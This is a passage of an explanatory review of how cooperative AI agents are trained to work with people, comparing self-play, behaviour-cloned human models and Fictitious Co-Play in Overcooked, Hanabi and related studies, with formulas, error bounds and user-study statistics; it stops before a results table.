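# Training Cooperative Agents Without Human Data: What Is Saved and What Is Lost With Real People

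## How agents learn to coordinate, and where human data enters

Human-AI coordination is the area of machine learning that studies programs, called agents, which carry out a task together with a person. An agent and its human partner may cook in a video game, play cards or drive on the same road, and neither does well unless their actions fit together. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement, which means that they perform the task repeatedly while a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. Because the task takes two players, the agent also needs a partner during training.

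A person can hardly serve as an agent's training partner, because training takes too long. The cooking agents that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained for *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* each went through a billion time steps. At five steps a second, the speed at which people played the same game, that would take more than six years without a break. Researchers therefore use a program as the partner. It can be a copy of the agent, a collection of other artificial agents, or a model fitted to recordings of people, and the agent adapts to whichever it trains with. Researchers disagree about whether the recordings are worth having. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained with a model of people worked better with real people than agents trained with one another. Strouse and colleagues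 later introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains agents only with other artificial agents, and found that its agents worked better with real people than those trained with a model of people.

### Policies, partners and scores

The setting is a two-player common-payoff game. At every time step each player chooses an action, the two actions together (and sometimes chance) determine what happens next, and both players receive the same reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for everything a player may have seen so far, the probability of each action open to it. Put policy A in one seat and policy P in the other, and the team's expected return is

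J(A, P) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance and over the random choices of both policies, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make early reward count for more. Published scores usually leave the discount out and simply count soups or cards. Since there is one J for both players, they have no conflict of interest. The trouble is all in the second argument: the designer chooses A and does not choose P.

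The best response to P is the policy A that maximizes J(A, P). To look for it, a researcher freezes P, so that it stops learning, and treats its moves as part of the environment. This leaves an ordinary one-player learning problem. The same method works with a population of frozen partners P₁, …, Pₙ. A plays each game with one partner drawn from the population, and training raises the average of J(A, P₁), …, J(A, Pₙ).

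Self-play needs no fixed partner because the agent controls both players, and training raises J(A, A). Population play varies the partners somewhat by pairing several agents at random while they all learn. However, Strouse and colleagues point out that in common-payoff games it encourages the whole population to play the same way.

A high J(A, A) doesn't show how well the agent works with an unfamiliar partner. Cross-play gives a rough estimate of this. The researcher trains several agents separately by the same method, usually changing only the random seed, and then pairs each agent with every other. In a table with the agents along both sides, the self-play scores lie on the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the mean of all the other scores.

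### Why success at Go does not carry over

Self-play has produced Go programs that beat human experts despite never playing a human in training. Carroll and colleagues argue that this did no harm because Go is competitive. They illustrate this with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, and then the human moves left or right.

In the zero-sum tree, whatever the agent wins, the human loses. The agent assumes the human will always pick the reply that is worst for the agent, so it moves right, expecting a payoff of 3. The human then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent moves left, expecting the human to play well and get them both 8. The human makes a mistake here too, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

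The asymmetry is general and follows from the definition of an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Suppose self-play has converged on an equilibrium, and a human then replaces the agent's training partner and plays differently. By definition, the human cannot gain from the difference. In a zero-sum game such as Go, the agent loses only what the human gains, so it gets at least its self-play score. In a common-payoff game such as cooking in a shared kitchen, both players get the same score, so the agent gets at most its self-play score and possibly far less.

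Coordination can also fail when the human makes no mistake. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but each player can follow a different one without doing worse. Conventions for cooperating cannot be mixed this way. Two oncoming drivers will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even though either rule works when both drivers follow it.

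Some evidence seems to count against this, since teams of people and self-play-like agents did well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues reply that these teams may have done well because of the agents' individual skill rather than coordination. That is a conjecture, but it explains why they wanted a test in which skill alone would not be enough.

### Overcooked

The test they built is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two players move around a small grid. To make a soup, they fetch three onions from a dispenser and put them in a pot. After the soup has cooked for 20 time steps, a player puts it in a dish and carries it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A player has six actions: moving in four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends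 on what the player is facing. A player can carry only one thing at a time, and can put it down on a counter for the other to pick up.

Five kitchens have become standard, and they differ a good deal in what they ask of a partner.

| Kitchen | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Both cooks work in one tight space, where they easily collide. The difficulty is in the movement. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a separate room. One is close to the serving counter and far from the ingredients, the other the reverse, so the team gains if each does what is near. |
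| Coordination Ring | The cooks circulate round a ring. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, but if each picks a different one they block each other. |
| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach only ingredients and dishes, the other only the pots and the serving counter. Neither can deliver a soup alone. |
| Counter Circuit | Either cook can make soup alone by walking a long loop. Passing ingredients across the central counter is faster, though people do not see it at once, and the loop also raises the question of direction. |

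Cooks in Coordination Ring need almost nothing but a shared convention, while those in Forced Coordination, who cannot collide, need a joint strategy. An agent can therefore look like a good partner in one kitchen and a very poor one in another, and averaging its scores over all five kitchens hides the difference.

Versions of the game also differ. Carroll and colleagues used onions, counted points over 400 steps and trained a separate agent for each kitchen. Strouse and colleagues used tomatoes, counted deliveries and trained one agent for all five kitchens; their games lasted 540 steps between agents and 300 steps with people. Ten deliveries are worth 200 points, but converting the units does not make the scores comparable, so only comparisons within one study are safe. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses the original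 five kitchens and 400-step games.

### Hanabi

The difficulty in Overcooked is largely timing and position, while in the card game Hanabi it is communication. Two to five Hanabi players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

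On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card, or plays a card. A hint uses one of eight information tokens and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match a named colour or rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card is not the next one on its stack, the team loses one of three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its last life, or one round after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25.

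By Bard and colleagues' count, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of each of the 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore also infer why a partner gave a hint. If a partner points out a single red card for no other apparent reason, the card is probably playable, even though nobody has said that it is a 1. Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Suppose Anna tells Carl that he holds a 2, which he will assume is playable. Ben, who sits between them, sees that it is the red 2 and that the red 1 has not been played. He concludes that Anna would give such a misleading hint only if he held the red 1 himself. He plays it and Carl then plays the 2, so the team has played two cards using one hint.

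Self-play fails badly when a partner does not know the convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with what was then the strongest learning method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The rules treat all colours alike, so they give no reason to prefer one such code over another, and each training run settles on its own by chance.

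Hanabi scores should also be compared with care, because papers score lost games differently. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule. In their games with people, Hu and colleagues let the team keep the points it had. The difference in scores is large for partners who often lose all their lives.

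### Copying people

If the agent lacks human conventions, the obvious remedy is to record people and train a program to imitate them. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, in which an ordinary classifier learns to predict a person's action from the situation at each moment of a recorded game. Carroll and colleagues did this with 12 to 17 recorded games between people for each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a clone on each half to serve as a human proxy. One clone, the training proxy, was the agent's partner during training. The other, the test proxy, stood in for people in the test and was used only to score the agent.

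A well-known weakness of clones is that they learn only from situations that people got into. Sooner or later a clone makes a mistake that people would not have made, which puts it in a situation for which it has few or no examples, so another mistake is more likely. This gap between training and use is called distribution shift. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates an older bound on the resulting loss. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step of a game of H steps, its expected loss relative to the demonstrator is, up to a constant factor, at most the smaller of H and εH², measured in units of the largest reward for one step. The H is squared because about εH first mistakes are expected, and each can spoil up to H steps. For a game of 400 steps, one error in a thousand gives an εH² of 160. One in a hundred gives 1,600, which is more than the 400 units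 available in the whole game, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The calculation is only a guide, because it assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and people do not. But the failure is easy to observe. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in one place. (Strouse and colleagues found that their own clones did not need the rule.) When paired with themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average human in three of the kitchens and much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In three-player Hanabi, where one misread hint can ruin a game, Dizdarević and colleagues had 46,525 recorded games to learn from, but teams of their clones still scored zero in about 71 per cent of games.

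One remedy is to collect more data from people during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, adds the answers to the data and retrains. It did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, although *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no number of such queries beats plain cloning. Coordination needs the extra data more than solo driving does, because the recordings show people working with other people, while in training the human clone is paired with an agent that is still learning and behaves like nobody in the data. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the clone's errors in such situations,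 and they suggest periodically recording people with the current agent and retraining the clone on the new recordings.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Work on coordination with unfamiliar partners uses two similar-sounding terms. Hu and colleagues define one of them, zero-shot coordination, through an engineering problem. Several firms each build an agent, and the agents will have to work together in games that nobody knows in advance. The firms may agree on a training method but not on the policies it produces, and the problem is which method to choose. In this strict sense, the partner is always trained by the same method, and the agent has no recordings of its partner's behaviour and no time to adapt. Cross-play is the natural measure of this kind of coordination.

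Ad hoc teamwork means working with an unfamiliar partner of any origin, and it usually allows the agent to learn about that partner as they play. Bard and colleagues, for example, propose that an agent see ten games played by its future team-mates before it joins them. Coordination with people is a form of ad hoc teamwork, because people are not produced by a training algorithm and they bring habits from outside the game. Many authors use the terms loosely, however, and Strouse and colleagues treat them as synonyms.

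*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) argues that an optimal algorithm for the strict problem, as Hu and colleagues formalised it, would still contain arbitrary rules for breaking ties. If every firm runs the same algorithm, their agents will break ties the same way and so coordinate through the kind of hidden agreement that the problem was meant to exclude, and that a human partner would not share.

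Hu and colleagues came to regard high cross-play as necessary for playing well with humans. This is a sensible rule of thumb for self-play methods, because if two runs of one method cannot understand each other, a person is unlikely to understand either. It is less convincing for agents trained to follow a human lead, since two followers may do badly together because each waits for the other. High cross-play also does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

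### Four places for human data

Human data can enter a project of this kind at four points, and the phrase "without human data" usually covers only two of them.

Human data can supply training partners. Carroll and colleagues paired their agent with a clone, a model trained to imitate human play, and trained the agent as the clone's best response. The agent doesn't need to act like a person as long as it plays well with one.

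It can also act as a penalty on the agent's own policy. The agent trains in self-play, and its loss includes a term that grows as its action probabilities move away from those of a clone. The usual term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given situation is

KL(clone ‖ agent) = Σ clone(a) · log[ clone(a) / agent(a) ],

summed over the actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree and becomes very large when the agent almost rules out something that the clone would often do. Dizdarević and colleagues give this term a weight λ and the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss a weight of 1 − λ, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3 for their human proxies. No imitation of a person sits in the second seat here. The data pull the agent itself towards human habits, and in self-play its partner, being a copy, comes along.

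Human data can also enter when researchers choose among trained agents, which is easy to overlook. Strouse and colleagues used no human data to train their Fictitious Co-Play agents, but they did record people and train a test proxy on half of the recordings. They used scores with held-out partners, including this proxy, to guide their choice of which agents to test with people. They also used the proxy to help choose the size of the partner population. The agent and the proxy delivered 8.4 soups a game with 4 training partners, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128, so the researchers settled on 32. Very little human information passes into an agent this way, and since the curve is almost flat beyond 32, a somewhat larger population would have served about as well. The claim in their title fairly describes the training, though the project as a whole still needed recordings.

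The last place human data enters is the final test. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play with their agents, and later papers still test with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports games with 40 people as well as with proxies built from human demonstrations, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 people for two of the kitchens, at 11 dollars each. Testing with a proxy is cheaper, but the proxy also has to be built from recordings of people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* scores agents with six kinds of partner, including a behaviour-cloned human proxy.

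## The case for training with models of people

Training an agent with copies of itself builds in the assumption that its partner will act as it would in the same position. This assumption is wrong when the partner is a person, so the agent's play suits a copy of itself rather than the person. Researchers who train with models of people want a more accurate assumption, and they hold that it need not be much more accurate. Carroll and colleagues deliberately used the simplest human model they could, a behaviour clone, reasoning that if a naive model already helps, a more sophisticated one will too.

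A clone is an imperfect model of a person, but it is a better one than a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues tested this on games that people played with their agents by measuring how well each program predicted the person's next action. They used cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the action the person took. The clones predicted people fairly well and the self-play agents predicted them badly, even though the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001. This adjustment mostly helped the self-play agents, because they were the ones most often confident and wrong.

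Robotics researchers had planned around imperfect people for years, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, raised this as an objection. The paper's new contribution was the comparison with self-play, when self-play was succeeding in one game after another.

### Learning to cook with a clone

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. This left about 18,000 time steps per kitchen, or about an hour of play at five steps a second.

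An hour is very little data, so the researchers reduced each clone's input from the whole kitchen to 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, the nearest empty pot and the other player. They trained five clones on the training proxy's half of the recordings and five on the test proxy's half, then chose one from each group by hand so that the test proxy scored slightly higher than the training proxy. They wanted this gap because the test proxy stood in for real people, who usually play a little better than their clones.

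The researchers trained the agent with the frozen training proxy as its partner, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in small steps.

At first, when the clone was a competent cook, the agent often did next to nothing. The clone's deliveries earned reward for both of them, so the agent never learned that it could earn more by cooking. Carroll and colleagues therefore started the training in self-play and steadily reduced the share of self-play to zero. In Cramped Room, the reduction began after half a million steps and was complete after three million. They skipped self-play only in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone. In most kitchens, then, an agent "trained with a human model" had learned to cook with itself before it learned to cook with something like a person.

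They compared this agent with a self-play agent, with agents from a population of three that trained together, and with the clone itself in the agent's seat. They also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test proxy, the very partner it would meet in the test. No real project could do this, but it gives an estimate of the best score that anyone could reach with that partner. Call the self-play agent S, the gold standard G and the test proxy H. The points that self-play loses on meeting H then split into two parts:

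J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [ J(S, S) − J(G, H) ] + [ J(G, H) − J(S, H) ].

The first bracket is the loss from having a slower, clumsier partner, and training the agent cannot recover it. The second is the loss from having trained with the wrong partner.

The gold standard scored less with the proxy than self-play agents scored with themselves, so some of the loss was unavoidable. But the self-play and population agents scored well below the gold standard, so some of their loss was avoidable. They struggled even to match the clone, which had not been trained to maximize the score. The agent trained with the clone beat them, and its remaining gap to the gold standard came from the difference between the clone and the proxy.

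### Sixty people

The simulation was an easy test because the test proxy and the training proxy were built with the same method and the same 64 features, from two halves of the same set of recordings. For a harder test, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each person with one type of agent for all five kitchens.

The clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained by self-play and population-based training in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of the two in the other two kitchens. The three agents' average scores differed by more than chance would likely explain (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent beat self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than with another person.

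That result excludes 41 of at most 300 games. The researchers removed some because the person did nothing or the game broke off, and others because the person hardly tried to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these uncooperative participants, who knew their partner was an AI, were trying to find out where it would fail. When the uncooperative games are included, the overall effect falls to F(2,250) = 4.10. (The paper again reports p < .01, but these figures give a p-value of about .018.) The advantage over population-based training remains significant, but the advantage over self-play does not (p = .06). Excluding such games is defensible, and the three groups lost similar numbers. However, the researchers decided to exclude them after inspecting the games, and some of the people who use a new agent will also try to make it fail.

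One of the conference's reviewers also noted that the rival agents' error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens, so the statistics support an advantage over all the kitchens together but are much weaker evidence of an advantage in any single one. Another worried that people had played the kitchens in a fixed order, which the user study also kept. This can't have favoured one agent over another, because everyone had the same order, but it makes the kitchens harder to compare, since people had more practice by the time they reached the later ones.

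### Why people narrowed the gap

The advantage was smaller with people than with the test proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people adapt to the agent, which their proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same route, right and then down, even when its partner stood in the way. People learned this within a game and stepped aside, but the proxy never did. An agent with rigid habits gains most from a partner who learns them, so people's ability to adapt mainly helped the self-play agents.

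The clone-trained agent had fewer such habits. In Asymmetric Advantages it used both pots, whereas the self-play agents used only the top one and waited there for a soup while people filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring it kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but when fetching onions it tended to go around in whichever direction the person had chosen.

Two less interesting causes may have contributed to the shrinkage. A clone predicts real people less well than it predicts another clone. The user study also tested an earlier version of the agents. The researchers later improved the training settings and reran the simulations, but not the study with people, so some of the shrinkage may reflect weaker agents.

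The method is also limited because the clone never adapts to the agent, so an agent trained with it cannot learn to make use of a partner who adapts.

### Human or merely noisy?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the whole result. A clone picks its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, so it gets into situations that two self-play agents would never reach. The agent may have done better only because it trained on a wider range of situations, in which case any erratic partner would have helped as much as a humanlike one.

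They think this unlikely, for two reasons. The first is that population-based training should also make an agent more robust, but it failed in much the same way as self-play. This is weak evidence, because a population of three agents that learn together may offer very little variety. The second reason is stronger. In two of the kitchens they also tested a planning program, which computes a nearly optimal plan for both cooks and recomputes it after every move, so it doesn't depend on having met a situation before. It still did far worse with the test proxy than with itself, in large part because it assumed its partner would move efficiently. Experience of every state is therefore not enough if an agent's assumption about its partner is wrong.

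The planner's score improved when the researchers gave it the exact test proxy as its model of the partner. But when they gave it the training proxy, which is the realistic case, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. They had made the proxies deterministic to keep the computation manageable, so there was no randomness to break the loops. The planning experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that only states matter, but it doesn't support the idea that a rough human model is good enough.

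The paper does not include a partner that errs as often as the clone but whose errors are not learned from people. If an agent trained with that partner did just as well with humans, the recordings would have been unnecessary. According to a NeurIPS reviewer, the researchers ran a similar comparison during the review, using a "noisy optimality" condition from earlier work, but the paper does not report it.

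Carroll and colleagues describe another experiment they had not run, in which a single agent is trained on arbitrary kitchens. Such an agent would encounter so many situations that it might have to learn general ways of coordinating, perhaps the ones people use. Others have since tried this. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one such method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, as a way to learn general cooperative skills that transfer to new partners, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* adds varied partners to the varied kitchens. The noise explanation also looks stronger because Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with varied partners and no human data, outscored clone-trained agents in games with people.

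### Twenty clones instead of one

If training with varied partners helps, a designer who has recordings can use them to make varied partners too. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, trained agents with populations of human models. They used four new kitchens, with about 30 recorded games for each, and gave the agents a memory so they could work out during a game what sort of partner they had. One population consisted of 20 clones. They wanted one clone per person, but no one had played enough games to train one, so all 20 learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds.

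A second population consisted of 20 hand-written planners. Each planner lists the tasks that need doing, picks one and walks towards it. Its settings determine how far ahead it plans, how often it pauses, and whether it steps back after bumping into its partner. When the researchers fitted these settings to the human recordings, the probability of pausing averaged about 0.6 per time step across the kitchens. Human players spend much of the game standing still, which self-play gives an agent no incentive to do.

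Knott and colleagues scored the agents on their average reward with 20 held-out partners, ten of them clones trained on other recordings and ten planners. They also scored the agents on a set of unit tests, a software engineering term for small checks of single behaviours. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right action is obvious. For instance, if the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over its work.

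Twenty clones were better training partners than one on both measures. The single clone was the best player of the twenty, and all twenty learned from the same recordings, so the population had neither a stronger player nor more information about people. The likely reason for the improvement is that clones with different seeds agree where they have data and differ where they have none, so an agent cannot build its strategy on one clone's mistakes. This improves on Carroll and colleagues' method without requiring more recordings, but it also means that part of the benefit of "human" partners comes from variety that does not reflect human behavior.

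Unlike a population of clones, a population of planners did no better than a single one, or did worse. The best-fitting planners themselves passed 81 per cent of the tests on unusual states, against 21 per cent for the best clones, yet agents trained with planners mostly did worse than agents trained with clones. Knott and colleagues say that the result surprised them, and suspect that 20 very different planners made the learning problem too hard. Agents trained with a mix of ten clones and ten planners got the highest average reward, but half of the held-out partners were also planners, and the whole gain came from one of the four kitchens.

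In another experiment that bears on the noise explanation, they started training games from situations in the human recordings, which widens the range of states an agent sees without changing its partner. The agents passed more unit tests, but their average reward with the held-out partners stayed the same or fell. If the clone helped only by showing agents more states, the reward should have risen. The evidence is indirect, because these agents were already training with human models and had less to gain from new states than a self-play agent would.

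Knott and colleagues scored their agents without human participants. In early trials they had paired agents with real people, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to detect any difference. No agent they tested passed more than 65 per cent of the unit tests.

### What a small error can cost

An agent trained with a proxy for a person will provably do nearly as well with the person as with the proxy, but only if the proxy is very close to the person.

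Let a game last T steps, with a reward between 0 and R at each step and no discounting. Suppose that in every state the action probabilities of the proxy P and the person H differ by at most e in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This distance is also the smallest possible chance of a mismatch when two actions are drawn jointly, one from each set.

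Now imagine agent A playing two games side by side, one with P and one with H, with the same luck in both. As long as the games are identical, the partners' next actions differ with probability at most e. The chance that the games have parted by step t is therefore at most te. Until they part, the rewards are equal; afterwards they differ by at most R per step. Adding up over the steps gives

|J(A, P) − J(A, H)| ≤ eR(1 + 2 + … + T) = eR·T(T + 1)/2.

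Call the right-hand side D. The designer wants to know how much is lost by training for P and then playing with H. Let B be the best response to P, and let B* be the best response to H, which the designer would have preferred. Then

J(B*, H) − J(B, H) = [ J(B*, H) − J(B*, P) ] + [ J(B*, P) − J(B, P) ] + [ J(B, P) − J(B, H) ].

The first and last bracketed terms are each at most D, by the inequality above. The middle one is at most zero, because nothing does better with P than B does. The loss is therefore at most 2D.

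For a game of 400 steps and an e of 0.01, D is 802R. The most that anyone can earn in the whole game is 400R, so the bound guarantees nothing. The chance that the games have diverged by step t is at most 1 − (1 − e)^t, which is smaller than te. Using this tighter limit lowers D to about 303R, but twice that is still more than 400R. For the simple bound to guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the possible total, e would have to be about 0.00025, or one wrong action in 4,000.

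The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst after the first mismatch. In a kitchen, a cook who hesitates for one step usually delays the team by one step. The bound is also too optimistic, because it requires the proxy to be close to the person in every state, while a clone is close, at best, in the states that people visited in the recordings. It also assumes that the person follows a fixed policy, but people change their behavior as they learn the agent's habits.

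A copy of the agent is also a proxy for a person, but with a much larger e. The bound is vacuous for both the copy and the clone, so it cannot show which is the better training partner. A model closer to human behavior does not necessarily produce a better agent, as the planner that got stuck in loops illustrates. The case for human proxies therefore depends on experiments.

### Better models of people

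Not all experiments favour the crude clone. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which looks for human models that don't need hand-picked features, found that with its small amount of data, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated humans. When the human models started from optimal behaviour, agents trained with them did better than all the others. Carroll and colleagues' 64 features may therefore have mattered a good deal in making their crude clone good enough to beat self-play.

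Good human models may also need less human data than cloning does. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) starts with a distribution over policies a person might have and uses Bayesian inference to update it from the person's actions during a single game. This captures systematic deviations, the habits a person repeats, which a model that assumes independent random errors at every step would treat as noise. The method predicted people's actions and collaborated with them as well as imitation-based models did, while using far less data.

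The most thorough comparison of human models as training partners comes from outside Overcooked. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, developed an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds. The researchers recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and made eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning without human data, three were clones, and three combined a clone with planning. In the last kind, called piKL, a program searches ahead for moves that build the house quickly but keeps to moves that are likely according to the clone. The table compares one model of each kind with real people. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction, and the percentages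 show how much of the house the model or person completed when building alone.

| Builder | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
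| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicts the next move best but imitates a builder poorly, because its small errors accumulate, and after ten minutes it has built half as much as a person would have. Adding planning makes predictions of single moves slightly worse but the pace of building about right. Pace seems to matter more in a training partner. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others, and the models that combined cloning and planning produced the best assistants overall. However, most of the models used for testing were based on the same 18 recordings, which may have favoured assistants trained with those models.

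A good human model helped little without a learning method that could exploit it. With a clone as the fixed partner, assistants trained by PPO built between 0 and 7 per cent of the house. An assistant trained with the paper's own method, which learns to predict the plan and the person's moves separately and then searches ahead, built 27 per cent.

They then tested the assistant trained with the best human model on real people. With its help, people finished the house in significantly fewer actions than they needed alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate the expert. Carroll and colleagues likewise found in simulation that training a best response to a model of the person worked better than copying what a human partner would do. But both assistants learned from human data. The researchers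 didn't give people an assistant trained with one of the reinforcement learners as its human model, so the study shows that a good human model can produce a useful assistant, but not how much worse an assistant would be without one.

Newer imitation methods aim for variety as well as accuracy. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) imitates different styles of play and steers them with short verbal descriptions. In Cramped Room, the description that best matched the model's behaviour at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 was always that it grabbed onions quickly and put speed before precision. Knott and colleagues lacked partners that keep to one style for a whole game, and had to use 20 seeds of one clone instead.

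None of these models includes the adaptation that narrowed the gap in Carroll and colleagues' study. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) try to add it in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. In their example, a person and an AI must fetch a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and the hydrant is the closer tool for the person. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool will take the long way to the extinguisher. But if the person watches the agent and responds, the agent can save time by heading for the hydrant, because the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

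Their model has two layers. A clone supplies the way people act when they pay no attention to the other player. On top of it, Yu and colleagues assume that people guess the agent's goal g by Bayes' rule:

belief in g ∝ prior(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

Here the a's are the agent's moves so far, the s's are the states in which it made them, and π is how the person expects a player with goal g to move. The researchers take π from the clone, so the model person treats the agent's moves as if another person had made them. The agent then trains with this model and can learn to move in ways that show where it is going.

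The test was a game on an eight-by-eight grid. The two players cannot talk to each other, and they score only if they reach matching goals without colliding. About 1,000 people took part across all the experiments. The agent that took people's beliefs into account did significantly better with them than the comparison agents, which included a self-play agent, an agent trained with a plain clone, and Fictitious Co-Play. The game suits the method, because success depends almost entirely on guessing the other player's goal early, and the first layer alone required 190 people to play 30 rounds each. Even so, these results with real players are evidence that training with a human model can help more than training with varied artificial partners, provided the model includes how people respond to the agent.

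## The case for training without human data

A clone exposes an agent in training to human habits, but also to mistakes. Researchers who train without human data think the mistakes accounted for most of the benefit. In their view, an agent plays badly with people because it has trained with too narrow a range of partners, and a designer can widen that range without recording anyone. No single training partner has to resemble a person, as long as people fall within the range the agent has learned to handle.

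It is hard to know in advance whether people fall within this range, because the range is a by-product of the training runs. The position therefore depends on evidence from games with real people, as the case for clones does, and nearly all of that evidence comes from Overcooked.

### Ninety-six artificial cooks

An unfamiliar partner can differ from a copy of the agent by following another convention or by being worse at the game. Strouse and colleagues designed Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method, to provide training partners that differ in both ways.

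In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play, varying only the random seed that set the network's starting weights. Separate runs can choose differently between equally good strategies, so some agents may circle a kitchen clockwise and others anticlockwise. During each run, the training program saved a frozen copy of the agent every ten million steps. The researchers kept three copies from each run, for a total of 96 partners: the untrained agent, which acts more or less at random, the finished agent, and the copy that scored closest to half as much as the finished one. The weaker copies require no extra training, because every run passes through those stages anyway.

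In the second stage, a new agent learns to play with the 96 partners, one chosen at random for each game. The partners are frozen, so the agent has to adapt to them, and the group cannot drift towards a shared way of playing as it does in population play.

Training with a mixture of partners teaches an agent to adjust to its partner. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a corridor, and they score 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they collide. Half the possible partners pass on the left and half on the right. An agent that always passes on the same side averages ½. An agent that waits to see which way its partner leans averages nearly 1, minus whatever it loses by waiting. Training with the mixture therefore rewards watching the partner, whereas an agent trained with one partner only has to learn that partner's side. Watching helps only if the agent can remember what it saw. Strouse and colleagues'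 agents have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step of the game to the next.

Thirty-two runs cannot cover every convention in a complicated task. If a task has k independent two-way choices, and each is made by a coin toss in each run, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations. On average, 32 runs will include about 64 per cent of the 32 combinations that five choices allow, but only about 3 per cent of the 1,024 that ten choices allow. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because an agent can generalise to combinations it has not met, but Strouse and colleagues themselves warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population.

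### Bad partners matter more than different experts

To find out which differences between partners mattered, the researchers trained three more versions of the agent. The first trained with only the 32 finished agents. The second trained with all 96 copies, but the partners' networks also varied in whether they had a memory and whether their layers were wide or narrow. The third trained with finished agents whose networks varied in the same ways. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game.

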